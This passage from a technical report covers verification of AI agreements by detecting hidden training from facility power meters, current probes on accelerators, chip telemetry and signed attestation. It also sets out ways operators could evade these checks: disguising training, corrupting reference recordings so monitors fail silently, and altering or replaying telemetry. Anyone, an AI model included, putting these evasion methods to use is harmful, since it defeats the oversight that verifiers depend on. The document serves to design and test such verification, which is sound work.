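The researchers therefore also combined the scores from a whole day into one test, which gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. They still detected at least 87 percent of runs within a day under the hardest concealment they tested, which raised the training compute needed by 93 percent in small-scale experiments.

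All these rates depend on how realistic the simulation is. Ko and Zhu had no measurements from a large AI facility, so they could only compare the general shape of their simulated traces with published ones. Researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta told them that the behavior matched their experience. Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference, which they based on how serving software schedules requests. They gave it strong fluctuations to make detection harder, but they have not checked it against measured traces.

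The main tests also assume that the electrical equipment between the accelerators and the meter does not alter the rhythm of their power draw, and that the rest of the site draws constant power. But pumps and chillers in a real building switch on and off. A verifier would have to set a new threshold at each site, ideally from traces recorded while the site was known to be running no training.

Some training runs may also be too slow for the detector. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* cites measured power swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds. A run with five-second steps repeats at 0.2 Hz, below the detector's lower limit of 0.3 Hz. Multiples of 0.2 Hz, such as 0.4 and 0.6 Hz, might still be visible. The verifier could also search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames, because a 16-second frame contains fewer than two cycles at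 0.1 Hz.

### The minimum meter

To detect the simulated runs reliably, the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than 0.5 seconds. Averaging matters because a reading that covers a whole cycle includes both the high-power and the low-power phase. For an averaging time τ, the share of a swing at frequency f that remains is:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

| Averaging time | Share of a 1 Hz swing that remains | Simulated runs detected, at 20 readings a second |
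|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 100% |
| 0.5 seconds | 64% | 94% |
| 1 second | 0% | 32% |

With one-second averaging, the detector still finds about a third of the runs because not all of them have a rhythm of exactly 1 Hz. Without averaging, it also finds only 33 percent at one reading a second, and none at one reading every two seconds.

A meter that takes two readings a second can represent frequencies only up to 1 Hz. A faster rhythm shows up at a false, lower frequency, so one at 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz. The simulated detector could still find rhythms at these false frequencies. But many meters filter out frequencies they can't represent, so they would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

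A faster meter would also avoid some false alarms. Mughees and colleagues describe a lasting oscillation of about 14.7 Hz that investigators traced to one data center campus in Northern Virginia. An unfiltered meter taking two readings a second would show this oscillation at 0.7 Hz, in the middle of the search band, though averaging would weaken it considerably. A meter taking 20 readings a second would show it at 5.3 Hz, where it would not cause a false alarm. Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads*, reports an oscillation of about 50 MW at 23 Hz at a large load in Texas, which the slower meter would show at 1 Hz. Its cause is not public.

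The 15-minute totals kept for billing cannot show a one-second rhythm, because each covers about 900 cycles. The minimum meter would take 1,800 readings in that time. The totals may still contain clues about a site's customers. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) modeled data centers that mix inference with jobs that can wait in a queue. Demand for inference rose from midday into the evening, and the queued jobs filled much of the unused capacity at other times. A flat daily profile could therefore come from a long training run or from a mixture of other work.

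Operators' existing meters may also be too slow. The rack power supplies at the Meta site average their readings over one second, and the monitoring system records a value only every few seconds. The power supplies' readings are also too high, but a constant error would not hide a rhythm in the power draw.

Instruments for studying the grid are much faster. Engineers may need more than 30 measurements a second to see the oscillations that worry them, according to Zhang and Rose's presentation for ERCOT, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* (2026). Such an instrument would easily meet the detector's requirements if it recorded continuously.

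### Periodic loads that are not training

The detector identifies training by a rhythm in the power trace, but other workloads can produce the same rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested five such loads, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests sent at regular intervals, an oscillating power controller, and a load that performed every calculation of a training step but discarded the result. They used three classifiers that drew on features of the trace beyond the line's score. Each classifier mislabeled all five loads as training in at least 97 percent of traces.

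A better classifier could not completely solve this problem, because any method that uses only the power trace will give the same answer for two programs with identical traces.

Accelerators can also produce periodic power variations of their own. On a single A100, the researchers measured a variation at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that the chip's power management caused whenever the load changed over time. In a large facility, the variations of separate chips should partly cancel. Relative to the signal from synchronized training, this variation would be about 300 times weaker with 100,000 accelerators than with one.

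Periodic inference is probably a more serious source of false alarms. Wang and colleagues measured 405 inference runs and found a repeating pattern when the number of requests in progress stayed constant. Each group of requests started together and finished at about the same time, and then the next group started, so the period was close to the average time per request. Two-second requests would produce a rhythm of 0.5 Hz, which is inside the search band, and 20-second requests would produce one of 0.05 Hz. The pattern would be visible at the feed only if many servers worked in step, which could happen in large batch jobs, such as testing a model on a fixed set of questions.

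An alarm is therefore a reason to examine the site's records or inspect its work, not proof of training. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of spectral lines caused by their own instruments, and a verifier could make a similar list of periodic loads at each site, though this would require access to the equipment.

An agreement might also permit fine-tuning or training below a certain size. The detector would pick up the rhythm of permitted runs too, but it can't measure how many operations they involved. Energy totals give only a loose bound on that number.

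### Smoothing for the grid

Grid operators want to reduce the power swings that the detector relies on. Repeated changes in load can make the shafts of nearby generators twist back and forth, which may damage them. In February 2026, ERCOT's *LEL SSO Power Variation Consideration* (2026) proposed that a large load should not repeatedly change by more than 10 MW within five seconds. In June, *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026) proposed more precise wording that applies the limit to variations between 0.1 and 55 Hz, a range that includes the whole training rhythm.

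The limit was not yet a binding rule that summer. *Large Load Development*, from the regional reliability organization Texas RE, lists it as a proposal under development, alongside separate requirements for how large loads respond to grid faults.

To comply, the reference facility would have to cut its estimated 23 MW swing by more than half. The remaining 10 MW would still be 7 percent of its load, and the rhythm might be easy to detect because the detector compares it with other fluctuations at similar frequencies, which smoothing equipment often weakens as well. In the simulations, halving the strength of the swing near the rhythm's frequency reduced detection by at most 2 percentage points. Detection fell to between 45 and 63 percent when equipment removed 90 to 100 percent of the swing around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, and a completely flat load would leave nothing to detect.

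Storage at the grid connection can smooth the load. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) combines batteries for slower changes with supercapacitors, which store less energy but respond faster. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026) simulates a 40 MW battery with a 20 MW supercapacitor and adjusts the controls to weaken the strongest oscillation.

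Other designs work closer to the chips. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a filter and battery that smooth power at the rack. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage methods, covers server capacitors and Nvidia firmware that makes power rise and fall more gradually when a job starts or stops. Gradual starts and stops do not necessarily remove the rhythm in power draw while a job runs.

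Meta's software smooths the load without storage by running extra calculations on the accelerators so that their power doesn't fall while they wait for data. Ardestani and colleagues report that this removed the training pulses from the power trace of a very large cluster and slowed the training by less than 3 percent. The researchers did not design the software to hide training from a detector, and a trace that looks flat to an operator might still contain a faint line.

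The extra calculations also use energy. Suppose that communication takes up 30 percent of each step at the reference facility and that chip power would normally drop by 30 percent during that time. Filling the dips would then use an average of 9 percent of 70 MW, or about 6 MW, on work that contributes nothing to the declared model.

### Where a second meter would help

If storage smooths the load, the verifier can place a second meter between the storage and the accelerators, where the periodic power swings are still present. A meter on the storage would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge at the same frequency as the swings to even them out.

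| Where the smoothing takes place | Where a power meter could still find the rhythm |
|---|---|
| Storage at the grid connection | Between the storage and the halls, or on the storage's own cable |
| Storage in the backup supply or a row of racks | Downstream of that storage |
| Storage inside a rack | Inside the rack, between the storage and the servers |
| Capacitors inside a server | Close to the accelerators |
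| Extra calculations on the accelerators | Nowhere, if the calculations fill the dips completely |

A few fast meters, at locations the verifier chooses, might be enough to find a training run that occupies the whole site. Such a run would produce the same rhythm at all of the reference facility's backup supply outputs, of which there are about 100. Finding a run that occupies only one hall would require meters in every hall, though each would measure less unrelated load than the feed meter does.

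Storage inside the racks makes this harder, because the meters must go inside too and the reference facility has 3,125 racks. The verifier could check a random sample, but someone would have to open those racks to install the meters. With Meta's method, even a meter on the accelerator's own supply might show constant power, so the verifier would need evidence of what the chip was calculating.

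## Current probes on an accelerator's supply cable

The current in an accelerator's supply cable changes within milliseconds when the chip switches from one kind of calculation to another, so it provides some evidence of what the chip is calculating. Ordinary electricity meters average out these changes, but a clamp-on current probe can record them. Two studies published in 2026 used such a probe to recognize training on a single accelerator. Nobody has yet published a test on a large cluster.

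### How the probe works

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a thin, flexible coil of wire that closes around the cable without touching the conductor. When the current in the cable changes, so does the magnetic field around it, which induces a voltage in the coil:

v = (μ<sub>0</sub>NA / l) × dI/dt

N is the number of turns, A is the area of each turn, l is the length of the coil, μ<sub>0</sub> is the magnetic constant and dI/dt is the rate at which the current changes. A circuit then adds up this voltage over time to produce a signal proportional to the current itself. Micsig's *Rogowski AC Current Probe RCP Series User Manual* lists an output of 50 millivolts per ampere for the model in both studies, so a jump of 10 amperes changes the output by half a volt.

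The probe covers frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz, so it does not respond to steady current. After a sudden jump in current, its output fades by about 35 percent per millisecond. It therefore can't measure how much energy an accelerator uses, and the one-second rhythm of training is too slow for it to register directly. However, the fast fluctuations in current are stronger in some parts of a training step than in others, so the rhythm is still visible as a rise and fall in their strength.

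A feed meter can't provide the same information as a probe, however fast it samples. The fluctuations in power draw from 100,000 accelerators mix before they reach the feed, and the power supplies in between filter out many of the fast fluctuations. A verifier can recognize training from a probe on one accelerator, but from the feed only when many accelerators work in step.

The probe measures electricity that has already entered the site and branched many times, so it is not a boundary meter and its readings don't belong in any balance. They are more like a sample that an inspector takes from one container in a nuclear plant. The inspector can learn something about the other containers from that sample only if he or she chose the container at random. Kimpson and colleagues expect that realistic agreements will rarely give a verifier such close access to the hardware.

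Micsig warns users to fit or remove the coil only when the circuit is off, so the site has to interrupt its work and shut down the server first. A loosely closed coil, a cable that has moved or a strong magnetic field nearby can distort the readings.

### Recognizing training on unfamiliar models

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200, an accelerator similar to the H100 but with more memory. They recorded 930 traces of five seconds each, at about 10 million readings a second. The traces covered 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting, copying memory and leaving the chip idle. Each model ran inference and three forms of training.

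The classifier consists of two random forests, which are collections of decision trees whose combined votes determine the answer. One forest distinguishes AI work from other work, and the other separates training from inference. They use 30 properties of the trace, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how regularly its strength rises and falls. None of the properties depends on the absolute size of the current, so a probe that reads 2 percent high would give the same result.

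The classifier identified the type of work correctly in 97 percent of traces from models left out of the fitting. Always answering "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Accuracy was still 95 percent at 38,000 readings a second, because nearly all of the AI signal lies below 20 kHz, so inexpensive electronics might be enough.

However, the inference traces covered only prefill, in which a model reads a prompt. Real use also includes decode, in which the model generates the answer piece by piece.

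### Why the optimizer update stands out

A training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes the data. The backward pass calculates how each parameter should change, and the optimizer update then changes the parameters. Inference has only the forward pass.

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training. They attribute this to memory use, because the chip has to fetch every parameter and its related values and write the results back, but does very little arithmetic on each parameter.

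As a rough example, suppose a model has 8 billion parameters and the update moves 14 bytes for each, or 112 gigabytes. Nvidia lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second, so the update takes at least 23 milliseconds. It needs perhaps 10<sup>11</sup> operations, while the forward and backward passes need about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> for 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), the amount in a training step for most models in the study.

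The arithmetic circuits are therefore mostly waiting during the update. The current fluctuates less, and more of the remaining fluctuation is at low frequencies. The researchers measured the resulting dip as:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal's strength ÷ its median strength)

A flat trace has a depth near 0. A depth of 0.68 means the signal briefly fell to about a third of its usual strength.

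An operator who wants to hide training can change the program to make it look more like inference. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent on the models for which they report the slowdown. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the dip raised this to at least 98 percent. The study tried only four disguises, so others might work better.

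### Checking an accelerator against its declared work

A verifier can also look for departures from what the operator has declared, without knowing what prohibited work looks like. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so that they can be sure what the chips are running when they record the physical signature of that work. Later measurements would have to stay close to one of the recorded signatures.

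In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on one H200. The 23.4 hours of recordings included a small language model running prefill and decode, the chip at idle, ordinary training, hidden training and non-AI work. The signature check was trained only on the declared work, which was prefill, decode and idle.

The check used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits a set of recordings at random until each one stands alone. An unusual recording needs fewer splits. Its score is:

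s = 2<sup>−h/c</sup>

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the recording, and c is the number expected for a random set of the same size, about 10.2 with the settings in this study. A recording that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5. Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, or about 6.9 splits, so that 5 percent of a separate set of declared recordings scored above it.

The monitor examined a new five-second window every second and, to avoid alarms from single odd readings, raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden in declared inference, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. The median delay was 3.0 seconds among episodes that set off a new alarm. Another 47 began while an alarm was already active, and Kimpson counted them as detected.

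The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It raised none during the 28.5 minutes of declared inference, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 false alarms an hour.

The separation between permitted and prohibited work was also narrow. Declared recordings scored 0.39 to 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored 0.66 to 0.71. The hidden training in the study was not designed to defeat this check, and an operator who knew how the check worked might produce a signature closer to the declared one.

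### Classifier or signature check

| | Classifier for prohibited work | Signature check for permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | Examples of training, inference and other work | Recordings of the declared work |
| Meaning of an alarm | The work resembles training | The work differs from the declaration |
| Preparation | Tests on the verifier's own chips may be enough | Inspectors must control what the monitored chip runs during the recording |
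| New permitted workload | May look like training | Needs a new recording |
| Main weakness | Chips, models or disguises unlike the examples | A faulty reference recording |

The signature check is harder to evade in principle, because hidden training has to resemble the specific declared work rather than just look unlike training, which is enough to evade a classifier. The signature check also doesn't require a classifier developed on the verifier's chips to work on the operator's, which may run different models and software.

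Kimpson compared the two approaches on the same recordings. A classifier that had learned from both declared work and training on the monitored chip also found all 188 episodes but raised three false alarms in the 28.5 minutes of inference.

Classifiers fitted to traces from elsewhere did worse. Kimpson fitted two to Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces, and included their disguised training runs for only one of them. The classifier fitted without those runs missed every window of the hardest hidden run. The other caught every window of it but also labeled every window of permitted prefill as training. Differences in equipment and recording methods may explain part of this, so the result does not show that every transferred classifier would fail.

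An alarm from the signature check is less specific. Non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time because the operator had not declared that work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation.

The signature check also requires more from the operator, who has to declare every workload and let inspectors confirm it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors with code access might have to live on site for a time, with limits on their contact with home. Scher and Thiergart expect the type of data to have little effect on the signature, so inspectors could record a model's signature while it answers questions about sports and later check it while the model handles secret material they never see.

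### Faults in the reference recordings

One part of the reference trains the check to recognize declared work, and the other sets the alarm threshold. Whether the verifier notices a fault depends on which part the fault affects.

If inspectors forget to record the idle chip for either part, idling looks unfamiliar and the check raises an alarm whenever the chip is idle. When Kimpson included only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time. This made the monitor useless, but the verifier could see that something was wrong.

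The opposite happened when idle was missing from the first part but present in the second. Idle recordings still looked unfamiliar and scored high, but only 5 percent of the second part's recordings were allowed to exceed the threshold, so it rose from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so its output looked the same as it would at a site with no hidden training.

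An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by running training while inspectors make the recordings. Training in the first part makes the check treat training as normal. Training in the second part raises the threshold. In Kimpson's test, 18 windows of training, equivalent to a minute and a half, among 340 of declared work were enough to hide the hardest run completely.

The verifier can test for silent failures by running known training on the chip. The monitor with the raised threshold of 0.786 flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training, so a single test would have exposed the failure. After Kimpson added the 18 windows, however, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training but missed the hidden run. The test must therefore include work that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

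Inspectors also have to witness the recordings and spread them over several days. In a separate test, checks against a short reference from a single day flagged 29 percent of the same declared work on other days, compared with 11 percent of the rest of the run it came from. Inspectors in nuclear disarmament face a similar problem when they compare warheads with a reference warhead, because they first have to establish that the reference is genuine.

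### Probing a random sample

For precise results, a verifier might need a sensor on every accelerator. Baker and colleagues estimate that this would mean producing and installing millions of devices. The reference facility alone would need 100,000, which would produce about 3.5 petabytes of raw data a day at the sampling rate in Kimpson's study. A processor next to each probe could reduce each window of data to a few numbers. Operators would probably insist on this processing, because Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover model designs and even users' text.

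A random sample needs far fewer probes. If the operator misuses k of N accelerators and the verifier selects n, the chance that the sample includes at least one misused accelerator is:

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)<sup>n</sup>

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n accelerators from N. With 300 probes and 1,000 misused accelerators at the reference facility, P is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 percent.

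| Misused accelerators | 30 probes | 300 probes | 3,000 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a secret training run uses k of a facility's N accelerators, and k is a small share of N, about 3N/k probes give a 95 percent chance of measuring at least one of the k. Energy readings at the reference facility could not rule out a secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year. Such a run would occupy about 7,900 accelerators at 40 percent utilization, and 37 probes would have a 95 percent chance of measuring at least one of them.

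Misuse also has to be identifiable from a probe's readings. If it were identifiable on only 48 percent of misused accelerators, 300 probes would have a 76 percent chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, and the verifier would need about 620 probes to raise that chance back to 95 percent. These figures assume that the misses are independent, but a disguise that works on one accelerator will probably work on the others, in which case additional probes won't help much.

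The operator also must not know which accelerators the verifier is watching. If it knew which 300 were monitored, it could run secret work on the rest and give up only 0.3 percent of the site's capacity. The verifier could fit coils to many accelerators and record from a secret, changing selection of them. Sealed housings would conceal which coils are active. Regularly moving probes between accelerators would reveal the selection, because each move requires a shutdown that the operator would notice.

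At one false alarm per probe every 8.8 hours, 300 probes would produce about 800 a day, too many to investigate individually. A large training run should affect many accelerators at once and continue for days, so the verifier could ignore alarms unless they persist or occur on several accelerators at once. Kimpson did not test such a rule.

### Accelerators without their own cable

Both studies used the H200 NVL, a plug-in card of up to 600 watts with its own supply cable. Even on this card, a probe on the cable misses the current that arrives through the slot. The 700-watt version, which is closer to the accelerators at the reference facility, is a module that plugs directly into a circuit board, so it has no separate cable to clamp.

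Newer systems share even more of the supply. In the GB200 rack design described by Nvidia (2024), a copper bar that can carry 1,400 amperes distributes power. Each rack has 18 trays of four accelerators, according to Nvidia's documentation. For the later Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia advertises trays without internal cables.

A site with 100,000 accelerators in GB200 racks would have about 1,390 racks and 25,000 trays. One sensor per rack would be easier to install, but it would measure 72 accelerators at once, and equipment between the rack's busbar and the chips might filter out the frequencies that distinguish training. Kimpson did not test a probe on several accelerators at once. Sensors inside the trays would be closer to the chips, but the verifier would have to open the trays to install them or rely on the manufacturer to build them in.

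## Telemetry reported by the chips and the operator

Data center accelerators already contain sensors for power, temperature and activity, and operators read them constantly to keep their sites running. A verifier who used these readings, known as telemetry, would not have to install anything in the server trays. But the readings pass through the operator's software, so the verifier has to know how accurate they are and whether anyone has changed them.

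### From the sensor to the database

A power reading usually starts at a shunt resistor, a component with a very low, known resistance in the accelerator's supply path. The current produces a small voltage across the resistor, which a monitoring chip on the circuit board measures together with the supply voltage:

power = supply voltage × shunt voltage ÷ shunt resistance

If a 5-milliohm resistor on a 12-volt supply shows 50 millivolts, the current is 10 amperes and the power is 120 watts.

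The accelerator's built-in software, called firmware, averages these measurements and updates the result at fixed intervals. The driver on the server's main processor passes the result to other programs through a software library. Nvidia's library is called NVML, and its command-line tool nvidia-smi displays the same readings. A monitoring program on each server, called an agent, queries the library about once a second and sends the values to the operator's database.

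At the reference facility, reading nine signals from each accelerator once a second would produce about 78 billion values a day. At four bytes per value, that is roughly 310 gigabytes, about a ten-thousandth of the raw data from a current probe on every supply cable.

### What the signals measure

| Signal | What it measures | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Draw of the accelerator's circuit board, usually averaged | The rest of the server, and changes within the averaging time |
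| Energy counter | Running total of energy, in millijoules | How power varied between two readings |
| GPU utilization | Share of time in which at least one program runs on the accelerator | How much of the accelerator the program uses |
| Memory utilization | Share of time in which memory is active | How much data moves |
| Memory used | Space that programs have reserved | Whether they use it |
| Clock speeds | Cycles per second of the processor and the memory | Work done per cycle |
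| Temperature | Heat at the sensor | Fast changes in power |
| Link traffic | Bytes per second to the main processor or to other accelerators | What the data is for |

The signal called GPU utilization measures the share of time in which a chip is doing any work, whereas utilization in compute accounting is the share of the peak operation rate. An H100 has 132 processing units, and a program that keeps one of them constantly busy produces a reading of 100 percent while using less than 1 percent of the chip's capacity. Multiplying the reading by the peak rate therefore gives only an upper limit on computation, often a very loose one.

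Other counters give more detail. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a method for grouping programs by their power use and performance, uses separate counters for the activity of the processing units and memory. But reading some detailed counters slows down the program being monitored. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one monitoring method that relies on Nvidia's debugging tool adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to a program's running time.

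### How accurate the power readings are

Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the power readings reported by more than 70 Nvidia graphics processors. On the cards they could physically access, they connected an external meter between the power supply and the card. Nvidia's documentation gave an accuracy of ±5 watts, but the measured error grew with power and was usually within 5 percent, which would be 35 watts on a 700-watt accelerator. They attribute the error mainly to the manufacturing tolerance of the shunt resistors.

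If every accelerator at the reference facility read 5 percent low, the total for the chips would be off by 3.5 MW. If the errors were independent and typically 5 percent, they would largely cancel, and the total would be off by about 0.01 MW. Yang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the errors by model or manufacturer, but accelerators bought in one large order might still share an error if their resistors came from the same batch. Each card's readings had an almost perfectly linear relationship with its true power, so calibration could remove most of the error.

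The timing of the measurements causes another error. The A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averages only 25 milliseconds, so the readings leave out three quarters of the running time. When the researchers ran a load that alternated between high and low power every 100 milliseconds, the energy error had a standard deviation of up to 30 percent. Inserting short delays, so that the sensor sampled different parts of the cycle, reduced the standard deviation to below 5 percent. The H100 has the same gaps in its "instant" readings, while its default reading is a one-second average.

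These gaps matter less for a long training run. In 29 days, the sensor takes about 25 million samples per accelerator, and errors from the timing of those samples should mostly cancel unless the workload repeats in step with the sampling.

Newer accelerators still have some of these limits. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), Nvidia's instantaneous readings update only about ten times a second. Jain and colleagues cite an industry specification that allows a 700-watt accelerator to draw twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds, a spike far too brief for telemetry to show.

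The energy counter is more useful than power readings for measuring total energy. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses it as the main measure because one-second power averages blur short tasks. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data center models have the counter, as do server cards from Blackwell, the generation after the H100, and treats it as exact for its purposes. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) treats it more cautiously because of the gaps that Yang and colleagues found on the A100 and H100. The caution seems justified, since a total of incomplete samples cannot be more accurate than the samples allow. Yang and colleagues tested nothing newer than the H100's generation, so their error figures may not apply to Blackwell.

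Other sensors in the server allow a partial check. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) combines the energy counters of two Blackwell accelerators with counters in the main processors and the total power reported by the server's management controller. The part of the total that the counters don't account for includes losses in the power supplies and the power used by storage drives and other parts without their own sensors. In *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025), estimates of whole-system energy based only on the accelerators' reported energy were off by 28 to 44 percent on average, depending on the language model.

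### Recognizing training from nine signals

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether ordinary telemetry can distinguish training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a Blackwell data center accelerator. Once a second, they read GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic to and from the main processor.

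They calculated 166 features from each window of readings, which was typically 30 seconds long. Of these, 117 are simple statistics, such as the average and the spread, with 13 for each signal. Another 15 measure how closely utilization, power and memory use resemble their own values 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. The rest include the ratio of power to utilization, how quickly memory fills, and the share of time the accelerator is idle.

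A random forest of 400 decision trees used these features to classify each window with 98.2 percent accuracy. When the researchers trained the classifier on eight processor models and tested it on a ninth, its accuracy was at least 99 percent. A classifier trained on a single consumer card was often less than 50 percent accurate on data center accelerators.

The false-alarm rate was about 3 percent. If this rate applied to the reference facility while it ran only inference, the classifier would wrongly flag around 3,000 accelerators at any given time. A verifier could raise the threshold, but would then miss more training. Alternatively, it could ignore isolated alarms, as with current probes.

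**Disguised training.** The researchers also tried to hide training, as an operator might. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguises and refitted the classifier after each round. To simulate a new disguise, they left one family out of the fitting and tested the classifier on it.

| Disguise left out of the fitting | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Four families that used several accelerators | 99.6–100% |
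| Fine-tuning of a whole model, designed with knowledge of the previous classifier | 87.4% |
| Training at low utilization | 59.1% |
| Fine-tuning of a few parameters, designed with knowledge of the previous classifier | 42.6% |

In the last case, the small training job was mixed with a large amount of inference. After training on examples of this disguise, the classifier detected it every time, but an operator could keep inventing new disguises.

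Mixing also slows training. If the reference facility spent only a tenth of its computing time on a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the run would take about 290 days instead of 29. The 42.6 percent figure is therefore more worrying for small modifications to an existing model than for training a large new one. However, the largest tests used only eight accelerators, and none of the disguises used custom low-level code.

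Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to remain a useful clue because training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. But a verifier who doesn't know how much text the accelerator processed can't tell whether it trained on some text or ran inference on three times as much.

**The external power check.** For 49 workloads on a desktop computer with one consumer card, the researchers compared the reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall socket. Across the 13 workloads without disguises, the best fit was:

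wall power = 0.97 × reported power + 76 watts

For every 100-watt rise in the reported figure, power at the wall rose by about 97 watts on average. Individual readings scattered around this trend by about 38 watts, so the test confirms the trend but not the accuracy of each reading.

Power measured at the plug exceeded the card's reported power by 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but by 180 to 230 watts under some disguises, which made the main processor work harder. The card's sensors missed this extra load, so a meter outside the server may detect training that an operator has hidden from the accelerator's telemetry.

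### Who controls the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A cloud company monitoring a customer can usually assume this, because the customer controls only its own programs. An outside verifier monitoring the cloud company can't, because the company controls the driver, the agent, the network and the database. It could alter values, replay a recording of permitted work or leave out some accelerators.

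Rahman and Tajdari list three protections their method would need. The monitoring program must get its readings from a source the operator can't alter, the hardware must sign the readings sent to the verifier, and the server must start only an approved version of the monitoring program. Software alone can't guarantee any of these against someone who owns the machine.

### Signed readings and attestation

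A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key creates signatures, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. In remote attestation, a chip uses such signatures to show a distant verifier what it is and which firmware it runs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how the same keys could authenticate measurements of a chip's activity. A complete system could work as follows:

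1. The chip creates its key pair in a protected security module. The private key never leaves the module, and the manufacturer certifies the public key.
2. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
3. The module calculates a digest of the chip's firmware, a short code that would change if anyone altered the firmware.
4. The module signs the digest and the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the digest with that of the approved firmware.
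6. The approved firmware reads the chip's meters, and the module signs each reading together with a sequence number.

Each piece of evidence proves something different:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's certificate | The key belongs to a genuine chip | Whether someone has since extracted the key |
| Signed digest | The chip reported the approved firmware | Whether that firmware has security flaws |
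| Signed random number | The answer is new, not a recording | What happened between checks |
| Signed reading | Nobody changed the value after the chip signed it | Whether the sensor measured correctly |
| Sequence numbers | No signed reading from this chip is missing | Whether other chips are reporting at all |

These proofs hold only if the chip signs a reading before the operator's software can alter it. If the agent on the server adds the signature instead, a value the driver has already falsified will also get a valid signature.

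Tampering with the sensor would also go undetected, because the chip would sign the false value. The shunt resistors are on the circuit board, and hobbyists have bypassed them on gaming cards to draw more power than the cards' limits allow. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government determined to evade an agreement might invest heavily in physical attacks, which most chip security is not designed to resist because it protects the owner from others. To find missing chips, the verifier has to compare the incoming reports with a confirmed register of accelerators.

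Signed readings could include quantities that no outside meter can measure. O'Gara and colleagues list how often the arithmetic units are used, data moved to and from memory, traffic between accelerators, energy and clock cycles. A protected count of arithmetic operations would be the closest counterpart to a nuclear flow meter, because it would be a direct measure of computation rather than an estimate from electricity use.

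Clock cycles are easier to count securely, but they give only an upper limit on the number of operations. An accelerator with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and a clock of 1.7 GHz can execute at most about 590,000 operations per cycle, and it may execute far fewer. Signed clock speeds would still help the verifier match the original operating conditions during re-execution.

Confidential computing extends attestation to the program itself by creating a protected area in the chip and letting a verifier check which code runs there. In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes combining such proofs from all of a site's processors and network chips with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. An operator could then prove facts such as a model's general design without revealing its parameters.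 Aarne said that much of the technology exists in separate pieces, but that agreements can't refer to it until someone writes precise standards.

### Fleet monitoring and location checks

Nvidia offers some of these functions in a free service called Fleet Intelligence. Installation was optional when Nvidia announced the service in December 2025. The version Nvidia released in 2026 has an open-source agent that sends readings from accelerators, servers and networks to Nvidia's cloud service.

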